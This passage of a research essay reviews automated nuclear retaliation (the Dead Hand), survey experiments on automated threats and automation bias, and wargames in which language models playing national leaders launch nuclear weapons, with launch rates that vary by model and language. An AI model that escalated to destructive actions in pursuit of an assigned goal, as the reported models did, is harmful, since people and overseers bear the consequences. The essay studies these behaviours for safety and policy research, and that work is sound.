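The nearest real precedent is a Soviet system from the 1980s called Perimeter, or the Dead Hand. *Is the Dead Hand back?* (Podvig, 2026) explains how it fits into the wider command system, which Russia still appears to use. If early-warning sensors detect a nuclear attack, the leadership can issue a preliminary command, which allows reserve command posts to pass on a launch order but does not launch any missiles itself. The posts then wait for the order, but they can give it themselves if they lose contact with the leadership and have confirmed an attack, for example by detecting nuclear explosions on home soil. Perimeter's rockets transmit the order as they fly over the country, and missiles in surviving silos launch without any action by their crews.

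The Soviet "Dead Hand" system left the decision to launch to an officer in a bunker. Designers had considered a version that would launch the rockets automatically unless someone stopped it within a set time, but they abandoned it because the process might be impossible to stop, according to The Insider's *Times report says Russia reactivated its "Dead Hand" nuclear retaliation system* (2026). In 1985 a Communist Party official, Oleg Belyakov, complained that a proposal for a fully automatic system had received too little attention. According to Podvig's website, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2006), leaders would have switched that system on in a crisis, "with a notification to the adversary". They would then have visibly given up the choice of whether to retaliate, like the driver in Schelling's example who throws away the steering wheel. Podvig now writes that an automatic mode did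 exist in the 1980s, but he takes Belyakov's complaint as evidence that the Soviet Union did not use it.

The Soviet Perimeter system provides no evidence on whether such a threat works, because Moscow kept it secret. The journalist Nicholas Thompson said in an interview carried by KPBS (2009) that even the US secretary of state at the time did not know about it. Thompson thinks its main purpose was to restrain Soviet leaders, because if they were sure they could retaliate later, they could wait to find out whether a warning was false.

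### When the threat is worth making

The commitment argument can be written as a comparison of expected losses. Let *p* be the chance that the threat is carried out if the target defies it, *L* the target's loss in that case, and *V* the value of what it would give up by yielding. The target should yield when

*p* × *L* > *V*.

Suppose NATO would lose 100 if it fought and Russia launched, and 10 if it yielded. It should then yield if it thinks the chance of a launch is above 10%. If it thinks there is a 5% chance that a Russian president would launch, its expected loss from fighting is 5, so it fights. If a machine raises the chance to 90%, the expected loss is 90 and NATO should yield. But a 15% chance would also be enough, so Russia only has to raise the risk past 10%.

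A machine may also launch by accident when the target has done nothing to provoke it. If the chance of this is *a*, yielding costs *V* + *a* × *L*, and the condition becomes

(*p* − *a*) × *L* > *V*.

If the machine has a 2% chance of accidentally harming a target that obeys, the threshold for *p* rises from 10% to 12%. The target has less reason to obey as this risk grows.

The threatening state also bears this risk, because its victim would probably retaliate. Suppose the threatening state too would lose 100 in a nuclear exchange, and would gain 10 if the target yielded. Even if the target were certain to yield, automation would no longer be worthwhile once the total chance of an accident reached 10%. A risk of 1% a month would add up to more than that in the eleventh month. Russia might have to leave the system on for that long, since NATO could try to retake the territory as soon as it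 was switched off.

In practice, the threatening state can't be certain that the target will yield. If the machine is 90% likely to launch when the target defies the threat, the threatening state loses 90 on average each time that happens. Even if the machine never launches by accident, the threat is then worth making only if the target is more than 90% likely to yield. If the chance of launch is 15%, the target has to be only more than 60% likely to yield. A cautious leader should therefore prefer a machine that might launch to one that almost certainly will.

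### Russia invades Estonia

In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) tested whether people find automated threats more convincing. In September 2023 they recruited 800 UK citizens through Prolific, an online survey platform. The scenario was set in 2030, after Russia, still led by Vladimir Putin, had invaded Estonia. Everyone first read a version in which Putin warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces but did not mention nuclear weapons.

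They then read a version in which Putin explicitly threatened that Russia would "immediately launch at least one nuclear weapon" at military or civilian targets in Europe, including Britain, "at the first sign" of a NATO missile or air attack on its troops. About 400 people read that "Putin would make the final decision" and that British and American intelligence had confirmed his order to the military. The other 400 or so read that the response would be "completely automated". Russia's AI would launch if early-warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft, and "a computer—rather than Putin—would make the final decision". This group also read that intelligence agencies had confirmed the order and that the system "has been turned on".

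This imaginary machine would be much easier to set off by mistake than Perimeter, which required both confirmation of an attack and a loss of contact with the leadership. It would also remove the people who might notice an error. Podvig describes how the Soviet missile forces' command centre once issued a preliminary command by mistake. Only one missile division raised its readiness, and the others recognised the error.

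Respondents estimated how likely Russia was to use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line, as a measure of the threat's credibility. They also rated their support for British participation in missile or air strikes on a seven-point scale, where opposition indicated a willingness to concede. They then judged how likely Russia was to use a nuclear weapon by mistake even if NATO held back.

Automating the threat raised the estimated chance of a deliberate or automatic response by 12.3 percentage points and fear of an accidental launch by more than 13 points. It also made people less willing to fight. With the automated threat, 20% strongly opposed crossing the line, compared with 10.9% with the human one. Overall support for fighting was still 42–47% across the two versions, down from 54% when Putin had not mentioned nuclear weapons.

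These answers mean that *p* and *a* in the formula rose by about the same amount. The gap between them did not grow, so automation gave people no stronger reason to back down, yet more of them wanted to. In *Delegating Destruction*, the published version of the study, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) suggest that fear of an accident might itself encourage a target to back down. That would make sense if respondents assumed Russia would switch the system off once NATO backed down, but the threat included no such promise.

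The 12.3-point increase is also small given what respondents had read. If the system was on and would launch automatically, the chance of a launch should have been close to 100%. Many respondents evidently doubted that it would work as described, or that Putin had given up control.

### A second survey, and 117 members of parliament

Schwartz and Horowitz recognised that the sentence about a computer making the final decision was strong, since a real system might include an override. In February 2024 they repeated the experiment with about 1,060 members of the UK public, leaving out the sentences about who would decide. In October 2024 they put this milder wording to 117 members of parliament (MPs) through the polling company YouGov. Because the sample was small, each MP read both nuclear threats, in random order.

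| Effect of automating the threat | Public, 2023 | Public, 2024 | MPs, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance of a launch if NATO fights | Up 12.3 points | Up | No significant change (38.5% and 39.1%) |
| Opposition to fighting | Up | No significant change | Up |
| Estimated chance of an accidental launch | Up more than 13 points | Up | No significant change (26.3% and 28.2%) |

The MPs were about nine percentage points less likely to support crossing the line when the threat was automated, equivalent to about ten of the 117 changing their minds. Their average response on the full seven-point scale moved by only 0.18 points.

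According to the commitment argument, people yield to an automated threat because they find it more believable. Automation increased both belief in the threat and willingness to concede only in the first survey, which had the strongest wording. In the second, people believed the automated threat more but were not significantly more willing to concede. The MPs were more willing to concede but did not believe the threat more. The experiments therefore give some support to the idea that automation can make a target back down, but much less to Schelling's explanation of why.

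Schwartz and Horowitz offer two other explanations for the MPs' answers, neither of which the experiment tested. MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was in control, partly because nobody can bargain with it, and may have backed down to avoid the worst outcome. Or they may have thought that because the machine was unprecedented, it would give them a better excuse to offer voters. Seeing the two threats side by side may also have led some MPs to think their answers should differ, although Schwartz and Horowitz cite research that found little sign of this problem in similar experiments.

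### Voters and cabinets

Schwartz and Horowitz surveyed members of the public, although the British government would decide whether to defend Estonia. They argue that public opinion still matters because it constrains leaders. A prime minister would find it politically easier to back down if voters were willing to do so than if they opposed it. In an experiment they cite, members of the Israeli parliament were more willing to use force when the public favoured it, because they feared the political consequences of defying voters. They also cite a review of 162 pairs of experiments, which found that the effects on elites and the public differed in direction less than 2% of the time.

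Later evidence supports the link for nuclear weapons. *Atomic Responsiveness* (Herzog, 2025) describes an experiment on UK parliamentarians and on American and British government employees. High public support for a nuclear strike made them more willing to endorse using nuclear weapons first against a country that had none. Favourable public opinion also made them see other countries' nuclear threats as more credible, according to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does public opinion shape elite preferences on nuclear weapon use?* (2025).

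Public opinion can influence leaders, but a survey of the public is not a good guide to what a cabinet would do. A cabinet would have to weigh losing an ally if Britain backed down against putting a city at risk if it fought, whereas survey respondents face neither consequence. A cabinet could also question the intelligence, consult its allies and ask Moscow under what conditions it would switch the system off. It might have to decide before voters had formed an opinion. These differences could make a real government more or less likely to yield than the respondents were, so the survey percentages can't be read as the chance that a threat would succeed.

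The MPs are a better guide than the public. They put the chance of a Russian launch at just under 40% after either nuclear threat, whereas most of the public thought a launch more likely than not. But the MPs also faced no real loss when answering a questionnaire, and most of them would have no part in a cabinet's decision.

### Would NATO believe it?

In every version of the experiment, intelligence agencies had already confirmed that Putin's order was real. A real government would have to confirm this itself, which Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026) would be extremely difficult. Russia would be unlikely to show anyone the source code, which might reveal a weakness, and leaders are known to dislike giving up control. If claiming to have automated the threat were enough to frighten NATO, Russia could make the claim without building anything.

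They reply that the target need not be certain, and the earlier numbers support this. If NATO puts the chance of a launch at 5% under human control and 90% under a machine, a chance of about 6% that the machine is on is enough to raise the overall risk to 10%. But a confirmed machine raised the respondents' perceived risk far less than this example assumes. If a confirmed machine adds 12 points, one that people think has a 50% chance of existing should add only about six.

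In summer 2025, Russia's former president Dmitry Medvedev alluded to the Dead Hand during an online quarrel with Donald Trump. Trump did not back down and responded by ordering two nuclear submarines to be moved (Axios, *Trump orders nuclear submarines closer to Russia "just in case"*, 2025). Lavikainen (2025), in *US nuclear signalling towards Russia*, called Trump's response a surprisingly strong signal. Threats between language models in Payne's tournament also usually failed to make the opponent de-escalate. However, Medvedev's remark is only weak evidence about automated threats, because he did not claim that anyone had switched the system on and was not in a position to order a launch.

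### Would NATO automate its own forces?

In the first survey, automating the threat made no significant difference to the public's views on military spending or nuclear disarmament. Views on disarmament were already so negative after any nuclear threat that they had little room to change. Schwartz and Horowitz did not ask respondents whether Britain or its allies should build an automatic system in return.

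If both sides automated their threats, an accident on one side could trigger a launch by the other before anyone could explain the mistake. If each system had a 2% chance of an accident and the two were independent, the chance of at least one accident would be about 4%. Each state would bear the risk of the other's errors as well as its own, and might still not win the concession it wanted.

Some governments have made commitments that conflict with automating nuclear threats. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* cites a 2025 US defence law that calls for keeping a human in the loop for nuclear decisions, and an understanding on the subject between presidents Biden and Xi in late 2024. Britain and France have made similar commitments, but Russia has not. In 2019, however, the defence writers Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued that the United States needed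 its own Dead Hand to guarantee retaliation after a surprise attack.

Schwartz and Horowitz recommend that nuclear states protect their ability to retaliate, which would make automation less tempting. They also want these states to negotiate a ban on automatic launch, even though compliance would be very hard to verify. They recommend that NATO use wargames to work out how it would respond to an automated threat. Unlike the survey respondents, players could question the intelligence, call Moscow or automate their own forces.

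## Whether people follow machine advice in a crisis

An automatic launch system would take the decision away from people, but governments are more likely to use AI for advice, and some already do. In its war with Iran, the United States has used the Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sources and helps identify targets. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), it reportedly gets information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. A person still makes the decision, so the effect on escalation depends on what that person does with the advice.

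### Too much trust and too little

In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries killed three friendly airmen in two separate accidents. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes the accidents partly to errors in the missiles' automatic identification system and partly to an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. In 1988, the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification and relied on their own wrong judgement.

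The Patriot accidents are examples of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice when it is wrong. The Vincennes crew showed algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject good advice because a machine gave it. Either can lead to an attack that nobody would have ordered if they had known what was happening.

Researchers measure these tendencies by asking people for a first judgement, showing them a machine's advice and letting them change their answer. Suppose 200 people judge whether an aircraft is friendly or hostile. Half get it right at first but then receive wrong advice, while the other half get it wrong and receive correct advice. If 10 people in the first half switch, the rate of automation bias is 10%. If 50 in the second half switch, the other 50 have rejected good advice, so the rate of algorithm aversion is 50%. Overall, 60 of the 200 people, or 30%, have switched.

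The overall switching rate would also be 30% if 30 people in each half had switched. But automation bias would then be 30%, three times as high, and aversion would be 70%. A switching rate therefore measures how much the advice influenced people, but not whether they were right to follow it.

### Nine thousand people and a silhouette

Horowitz and Kahn used this method with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. They completed five practice rounds, with feedback after each, and then ten test rounds. In each test round, they had seven or ten seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft.

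After each answer, most participants received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst. The adviser either had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in training. The recommendation was wrong in half of the versions with advice. Participants who received no recommendation could not change their answer.

Participants switched in 23% of the rounds with advice. They switched more often in the harder rounds, and less often if they had done well in practice. They were more willing to switch for a human than for an AI if the adviser was fully trained, but the reverse was true if the adviser was still in training.

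The main finding is that people with some background in AI were more likely to switch after AI advice than people with very little or a lot. Horowitz and Kahn combined knowledge, familiarity and experience with AI into a single index. The estimated chance of switching was 20% for people at the bottom of the index, rose to 25% as their background increased, and fell to 16% at the top. They compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. On this account, complete beginners distrust AI, people with some knowledge trust it too much, and experts know when to check it.

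The curve only partly supports that explanation, because it shows switching of any kind. The most knowledgeable people may have switched less because they recognised bad advice, or because they ignored good and bad advice alike. The top of the curve also depends on few people, since only 25 of the 9,016 respondents answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

### Cadets against civilians

Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They also analyzed wrong and correct advice separately, using only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the answer against a guide.

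| | West Point cadets | General public |
|---|---|---|
| Practice rounds answered correctly | 77% | 52% |
| Switched after advice of any kind | 14% | 23% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, share of all easy trials with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, share of trials where it was wrong (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |

(The paper's text gives lower switching rates, 6.5% and 11.6%, without explaining the difference. On either set of figures, the cadets switched a little over half as often as the public.)

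The cadets were less than half as likely as the public to make an error by following the AI. The last row adjusts for differences in age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and trust in AI, so none of these seems to explain the gap. The cadets also paid more attention to how well trained the adviser was, switching in 8.5% of cases when it was fully trained and 4.6% when it was not. They switched at almost the same rate for human and AI advisers. The public's switching rate hardly changed with the adviser's training or with whether it was a human or an AI.

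Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI may explain the result, though they say they cannot prove this. Cadets knew much more about AI than the public did, but within the combined sample, people with more AI background were no less likely to follow wrong advice, which weakens the case for AI exposure. Something else about West Point may matter more, such as how it selects students or teaches them to make decisions. The two groups also differed in nationality, and the public took the survey in 2022, three years before the cadets. Kahn and colleagues argue that this gap matters little because recognising an aircraft doesn't depend on knowing about technology.

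The public's practice score is also a reason to be careful with the word "bias". With two possible answers, 52% is barely better than guessing. Someone who is guessing has good reason to accept advice from a well-tested system, and participants could not have known that the advice was wrong half the time.

Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets and civilians rejected correct AI advice equally often, in about 45% of trials. That figure probably overstates algorithm aversion. Each cadet completed five easy rounds, and the adviser was an AI in four of the nine randomly assigned versions, so 236 cadets should have produced about 524 easy trials with AI advice. The analysis covers 516, so it seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet. A cadet who was right, heard the AI agree and kept the same answer would count as having rejected good advice. The figures for wrong advice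 do not have this problem, because people counted as biased only if they changed their answer to match the machine's.

### An adviser at the table

Exercises with officials and experts are closer to a real crisis, but they measure much less. *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis* (Chivvis and Kavanagh, 2024) describes a Carnegie Endowment exercise in which technology and regional experts worked through a Chinese blockade of Taiwan. The organisers offered them an imaginary AI assistant that could suggest military actions and explain the likely consequences.

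The experts questioned the AI's suggestions. They wanted to know how the system worked and why it recommended each action, and they compared its advice with that of the people in the room. This took time, so Chivvis and Kavanagh concluded that AI could slow decisions down. Writers such as Laird expect autonomous weapons to speed decisions up, but those weapons fire without anyone stopping to question a recommendation.

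Players were also sceptical in an exercise on nuclear command systems that the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, ran for the US State Department. In *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context*, Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues (2023) report that players discounted information from AI decision aids and had more confidence in human sources. They recommend further study of the size of this gap. They also found that policymakers knew too little about AI to judge such systems, but they were unsure whether more knowledge would increase trust.

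The institute returned to the subject in April 2025 at a workshop with more than 60 officials and experts. *AI, NC3, and Strategic Stability* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2025) describes the four imagined futures they discussed, which differ in how much nuclear states rely on AI and what rules they have agreed on. In the most cooperative one, people control every nuclear decision, but some strategists doubt that they will keep that control under the time pressure of a crisis. Participants discussed these risks, but the workshop did not test whether they would take a machine's advice.

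Scepticism towards a new or imaginary system may not last. A review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Officials who have had a year of good advice from an AI adviser may stop asking the questions the Carnegie group asked. Chivvis and Kavanagh share this worry, and one of their experts compared an AI adviser to having Henry Kissinger at the table. A junior analyst might hesitate to contradict an AI adviser, just as they might hesitate to contradict Kissinger.

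Distrust of AI can also reduce the use of force. In *Algorithms and Influence*, Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg (2022) ran two survey experiments with American national security experts. The experts were less likely to take military action when an AI had analysed the intelligence than when people had. These experiments are more relevant to escalation than the aircraft task because respondents had to decide whether to act. But distrust favours restraint only when the AI's analysis supports using force. If an AI correctly reported that an apparent attack was a false alarm, officials who ignored it might retaliate for an attack that had not happened.

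### What players know about the rival's AI

In Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg's study, the experts thought an accident that killed American troops deserved more retaliation if it involved a rival's AI-enabled weapon than if it involved only human operators. In Lin-Greenberg's earlier studies, people retaliated less after losing a machine than after losing a crew. Uncrewed weapons may therefore reduce retaliation when they are the target but increase it when they kill someone by mistake.

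In 2023, CSIS ran games to test how much it matters whether a government understands its rival's AI. The 29 players, each with at least ten years of national security experience, advised Green State, whose ally was in a maritime dispute with a nuclear-armed rival, Purple State. CSIS randomly divided them into two groups. One received an estimate of Purple's AI capabilities compared with Green's. The other knew that Purple had AI but not how Purple used it in making decisions. Everything else was the same, including Purple's moves, which CSIS had scripted to become steadily more aggressive.

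In the first round, each player chose three responses from a list of 24 diplomatic, economic, military and information measures. Average severity did not differ significantly between players who knew about Purple's AI and those who did not. Players who knew chose the mildest type of response ten times, compared with four times in the other group. Those who did not know chose more responses of moderate severity (23 against 14), apparently to test what Purple could do.

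Purple then attacked two bases belonging to Green's ally, killing four of Green's military advisers. In the third round, Purple launched widespread conventional strikes, including on Green's early-warning radars. Players who knew about Purple's AI favoured limited strikes in return, while the others chose a significantly stronger conventional response, arguing that escalating would end the conflict sooner. The groups did not differ significantly in how they rated the risk of nuclear escalation in either of these rounds.

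This suggests that secrecy about military AI could make a conventional war more intense, but the evidence is fairly weak. This is the only significant result among the six main comparisons between the groups that CSIS reports. Even if secrecy had no effect, six independent tests would have a 26% chance of producing at least one significant result. The players also discussed the crisis within their groups, so the 29 players' answers were not fully independent.

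CSIS concludes from the lack of other differences that AI is not inherently escalatory, but the games did not test this because Purple had AI in both versions. CSIS lists a comparison with a rival without AI as future work. The players also had no AI adviser of their own, so the games do not show whether they would have followed one.

### Two Cold War games at RAND

The way a decision aid presents a crisis may also influence people. If it describes the loss of a city as a percentage, for example, a nuclear strike may seem less terrible. Some historical evidence for this comes from *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (Emery 2021), which used RAND's archives to compare two Cold War games from the 1950s, one designed by RAND's mathematicians and a rival version by its social scientists.

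The mathematicians wanted a game with fixed rules that could test strategies scientifically. Players managed the economies, alliances and armed forces of 19 countries and recorded their decisions on pegboards. A hydrogen bomb attack had a fixed effect. In one case, it destroyed 50% of a country's capital, 30% of its population and 30% of its military. Olaf Helmer, one of the designers, described a player as "something like an analogue computer". The game escalated to nuclear war several times. In one round, the United States and the Soviet Union began by bombing each other, and the player in charge of the Middle East then occupied both.

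The social scientists thought this was absurd. In their version of the game, specialists and, later, American diplomats played the governments of the United States, the Soviet Union and Western Europe. They could propose almost any action, and referees decided whether it was realistic. Another team introduced events outside any government's control, such as famines and the deaths of leaders. RAND played this game four times in 1955 and 1956, and nobody used nuclear weapons. One observer wrote that players felt "a sense of crushing responsibility".

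Emery argues that realism engaged the players' emotions and moral intuitions, while abstraction made it easy to launch. Later games at MIT, modelled on the social scientists' version, fit this account. The political scientist Reid Pauly studied 26 of them and found that players used nuclear weapons in only two. However, the players rarely gave moral reasons and instead talked about deterrence, their reputation and whether nuclear weapons would be useful. Emery answers that strategists had learned to leave morality out of professional discussions, which is plausible but hard to check.

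The two RAND games differed in many other ways. The mathematicians' players could see one another's boards, and Emery accepts that they may not have taken the game seriously or may have been testing its limits. Under the rules of the social scientists' game, most teams had to act as they thought their real governments would, and referees could reject moves that did not fit a country's past behaviour. No government had used a nuclear weapon since 1945, so players who followed these rules would have avoided using one whatever they felt. The two games' players also had different backgrounds and were not randomly assigned to the games.

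The mathematicians hoped that computers would eventually handle more of the detail, but their players used pegs and written rules, and no machine advised them, so this isn't evidence about computers either. The comparison suggests that a very abstract presentation might weaken restraint. Researchers could test that by giving two groups the same crisis and advice, but describing the casualties to one group as percentages and to the other as people.

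### Advice without a right answer

An aircraft is either friendly or hostile, so a researcher can tell whether someone was right to follow a machine's identification of it. A decision about whether to retaliate after an attack can't be checked this way, because the right choice depends on what the other side will do next and how much risk a government is willing to accept. If an AI recommends an airstrike and an official agrees, the official may have been too trusting or may have found the argument convincing. A researcher would have to decide that the airstrike was wrong before counting the choice as automation bias.

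In *Strategic Algorithmic Advice*, Rebholz (2025) had 107 people play sellers competing on price, in a game whose best strategies can be calculated from the rules. Some players received advice that pushed them towards higher prices, and it had an effect at first. The game resembles a crisis in that each player has to anticipate a rival, but a government facing an invasion cannot calculate its best response.

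Even when there is no right answer, researchers can measure the influence of advice by comparing how far people move towards it with how far they would have moved if they had followed it fully. After losing a drone, Lin-Greenberg's officers gave an average response of 3.11 on a five-step scale, where 5 meant an airstrike. Suppose an AI had then recommended an airstrike, and the officers had moved a third of the way towards it. Their average would have risen to 3.74, the same as for officers who had lost a crewed aircraft and had its pilot captured. If the AI had recommended doing nothing, moving a third of the way towards that advice would have lowered the average to about 2.4. Trust in a machine can escalate or calm a crisis, depending on its advice, so it matters that language models playing leaders have often chosen to escalate.

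It is unclear whether people would rely on AI more in a real crisis than in the aircraft task. Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021), in *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*, found that as tasks became harder, people relied more on algorithms relative to the views of other people. Horowitz and Kahn also found more switching in harder rounds, but those rounds were hard because participants could not see the aircraft clearly. A decision about retaliation is hard partly because people want different things, and an official may see no reason to let a machine choose between them.

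The adviser in the aircraft task also gave only a verdict, while a language model can produce arguments for its recommendation and responses to objections. Participants always committed to an answer before they received the advice. In an operations room, the machine's recommendation may arrive first, before an officer has formed a view to compare it with. The experiments also miss cases in which people fail to act because a machine has given no warning, as Kahn and colleagues acknowledge. A commander could make this mistake by trusting an early-warning system that has failed to detect an attack.

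Organisations can also make people defer to a machine whether they trust it or not. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers said staff sometimes spent as little as 20 seconds checking a target proposed by Lavender, an AI system used in Gaza. Rautenbach (2025), in *Play to prevent*, treats this as a warning about the loss of human control, but notes that the testimony is largely unverified. Kahn and colleagues think reports of decisions within seconds were probably wrong, and that Israel's use of the system reflected the level of confidence its commanders had accepted. If an army's rules require officers to approve whatever the software rates as likely enough, training them to be more sceptical will make little difference.

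Rautenbach proposes comparative wargames in which only some teams have an AI decision aid. Researchers could observe groups making a series of decisions with incomplete information, where each choice has consequences. But comparing teams with and without an aid would show only the effect of the particular advice the aid gave. To find out how far people follow a machine, researchers would need to give some teams an aid that recommends a strike and give other teams, in the same crisis, an aid that recommends waiting.

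## Whether the escalation comes from the model or from the game

If officials even partly follow a machine's advice, it matters whether the machine tends to recommend force. Language models playing national leaders have often escalated, but researchers disagree about why. If the tendency comes from the model, it will probably show up in other tasks, and a government would need a different model or different training. If it comes from the game, it depends on what people ask the model to do, and better instructions might be enough.

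Researchers have suggested three sources of the escalation: the human feedback that companies use in training, the writings on nuclear strategy in the models' training data, and the goals and moves that a game gives its players.

### Feedback from human raters

Chatbots are usually trained first to predict text and then to give the kinds of answers that human raters prefer. Payne thinks this second stage explains why GPT-5.2 was so restrained in games without a deadline. Raters reward helpful and harmless answers, so a model may learn to avoid escalation for its own sake, even when it is losing. On his account, the training makes the model very reluctant to escalate but does not rule it out, and a deadline that makes defeat certain can overcome that reluctance. Even then, GPT-5.2 showed some restraint by trying to limit its nuclear strikes to military targets.

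Panda and Reddie say Payne hypothesizes that human feedback makes models "escalation-happy", which is nearly the reverse of what he argues. Payne offers only conjectures about why the models escalate. Training may have taught them how to escalate but not how to give in, or they may treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. They may use tactical nuclear weapons readily because they have read Cold War strategists who considered such weapons usable, or because they feel no fear. Payne can't test these ideas without access to the companies' training methods, and he accepts that GPT-5.2 may differ from its rivals for other reasons, such as a different underlying model.

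Rivera and colleagues found that GPT-4-Base, which had only been pretrained on text, was far more violent than GPT-4. This also suggests that training on feedback reduces escalation more than it increases it. If that gap is typical, the tendency to escalate is already present after pretraining.

### What the models have read

Panda and Reddie think models escalate because of the texts they are trained on. The classic books on nuclear strategy, by writers such as Schelling, Kahn, Bernard Brodie and Robert Jervis, are about threats, commitment and resolve. Scholars have written much less about keeping an intense conventional war from turning nuclear, or about ending a nuclear war after a few strikes. Most surveys and wargames on the subject also begin when leaders are already considering nuclear use. A model trained on this literature therefore learns from many arguments for escalating and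 few for stopping.

Official statements may add to the imbalance. Deterrence works only if the other side believes the threat, so governments exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons. Officials discuss the limits of those threats in private, and little of that discussion reaches the open internet or the models' training data.

Panda and Reddie also note that the literature favors victory over defeat, which may be why models escalate when they are losing. They suggest that strategists write more about how to tolerate defeat when the alternative is general nuclear war, partly because future models will be trained on it. They call their account plausible rather than proven, and say that reasoning about how a model weighs its sources is "fraught with uncertainty". Companies do not publish their training data, so outsiders cannot measure the imbalance.

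Some evidence suggests that models repeat what they have read instead of responding to the game. In Napoleonic wargames run by League and Dawson, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier in the game. But a model that repeated the history of nuclear crises would not use nuclear weapons, because every crisis since 1945 has ended without nuclear use. Panda and Reddie's explanation of the nuclear strikes therefore works only if the models follow the theorists rather than the historical record.

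Their account also has trouble explaining the differences between models, because shared training text can only explain a tendency they have in common. The large companies' models were presumably all trained on Schelling and Kahn, yet when they were winning Touchent's game, Claude Opus 4.6 never launched and GPT-5.2 launched in at least 93% of runs in every language.

### A border dispute, played three ways

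Dustin League and William Dawson, analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, began with a game in which they expected the models to escalate. A long and bitter border dispute between two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, had become a military crisis. The models playing the countries chose their own aims and described their moves in their own words. Over several turns, the models carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war.

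League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, which tilted the balance in its favour. The two countries again found ways out of the crisis, this time without even a demonstration. In the third version, Red had the explicit objective of resolving the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

League and Dawson suggest that models escalate because of the objectives a game gives them rather than a disposition of their own. If so, earlier studies have measured the games rather than the models. The models could still be dangerous, because a government using one in a crisis would also give it objectives, and the wording of those objectives would matter for safety.

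They stress that their evidence can't settle the question, because they played each version only a few times. Suppose they had played the second and third versions three times each, and nuclear weapons were used in every game of the third but none of the second. If the new objective had made no difference, chance would still put all three nuclear games in the third version one time in 20. The article also doesn't name the model, so it is unclear whether other models would behave the same way.

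The comparison with Payne's tournament is harder to interpret. His models had a contest to win and picked their moves from a menu of 30 options. League and Dawson's models could make free-form moves throughout and, in the first two versions, had no assigned goal. Either difference could explain why their models found a way out of the crisis and Payne's rarely did. League and Dawson do not know which difference mattered, and they call this "the entire problem".

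Payne's briefings pushed his players towards force. The briefing for the scenario about an imminent nuclear attack says that success "requires decisive nuclear action". The one for the scenario about a threatened government mentions the nuclear taboo but adds that "all options must be considered". Claude justified pressing its advantage by citing a line from the briefings about an opportunity that might not come again. The scoring also favoured force, because a threat against cities counted as much weaker until somebody had used a nuclear weapon.

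Payne also addresses the worry that the Cold War setting steered the models. He had each model play both sides, and each kept its distinctive style when it switched. The models also behaved differently from one another in the same scenario. In the crisis about wavering allies, Claude and Gemini reached threats against cities and finished in 16 turns, while two copies of GPT-5.2 never went beyond nuclear signalling. The game alone can't explain that difference. But every model faced the same pressure to escalate, so the game could still have pushed all of them higher than they would otherwise have gone.

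*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) compares models with human participants in geopolitical scenarios and finds that both chose more severe actions in the second round than in the first. Because people escalated too, the way the scenarios unfolded probably accounts for some of the models' escalation.

### The same game in another language

Changing one thing and keeping the rest of the game fixed separates these explanations more cleanly. Touchent varied the language and kept the rules, the position and the instruction to win the same in English, Japanese, French and Portuguese.

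The three Claude models launched much less often in Japanese than in English when the sides were level or Alpha was winning, in 5 of 180 runs compared with 52 of 180. With the sides level, Claude Sonnet 4.6's launch rate fell from 93% in English to 17% in Japanese. When Alpha was losing, Claude Opus 4.6's rate fell from 90% to 43%, but Sonnet still launched in 90% of runs.

Touchent then separated the language of the prompt from the language of the reasoning, using Claude Sonnet in the situation where Alpha was already winning. Each figure comes from 30 runs.

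| | Told to reason in English | Told to reason in Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt in English | 93% launched | 37% launched |
| Prompt in Japanese | 80% launched | 7% launched |

The language the model reasoned in mattered much more than the language of the prompt. A poor translation can't explain the drop in the top row, because the model read the same English description of the game in both cases. Even the instruction to reason in English had a large effect. Without it, Sonnet launched in only 40% of runs with the English prompt.

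Touchent suggests that Japanese writing links nuclear weapons more closely to their victims than English writing does. The prefix *hibaku*, meaning exposed to the atomic bomb, forms single words for a bombed piano, streetcar or tree, and Japanese Wikipedia has articles on several of these that have no English equivalent. In the original English runs, Sonnet also launched less often when its reasoning used moral terms (1 of 13 runs) than when it did not (11 of 17). This doesn't show that the terms caused the restraint, since the model may have used them because it was already going to hold back.

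These results favour Panda and Reddie's account, because the game stayed the same and the model apparently drew on different parts of its training data. But English did not always produce the most launches. When Alpha was winning, Gemini Pro 3.1 launched in 53% of runs in English, 13% in Japanese and 100% in both French and Portuguese. Four other models, including GPT-5.2, launched in at least 83% of runs in every language and situation. Touchent could not explain those four models' launches by language. The instruction to win is an obvious possible cause, but the experiment never varied it.

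### One sentence about being tested

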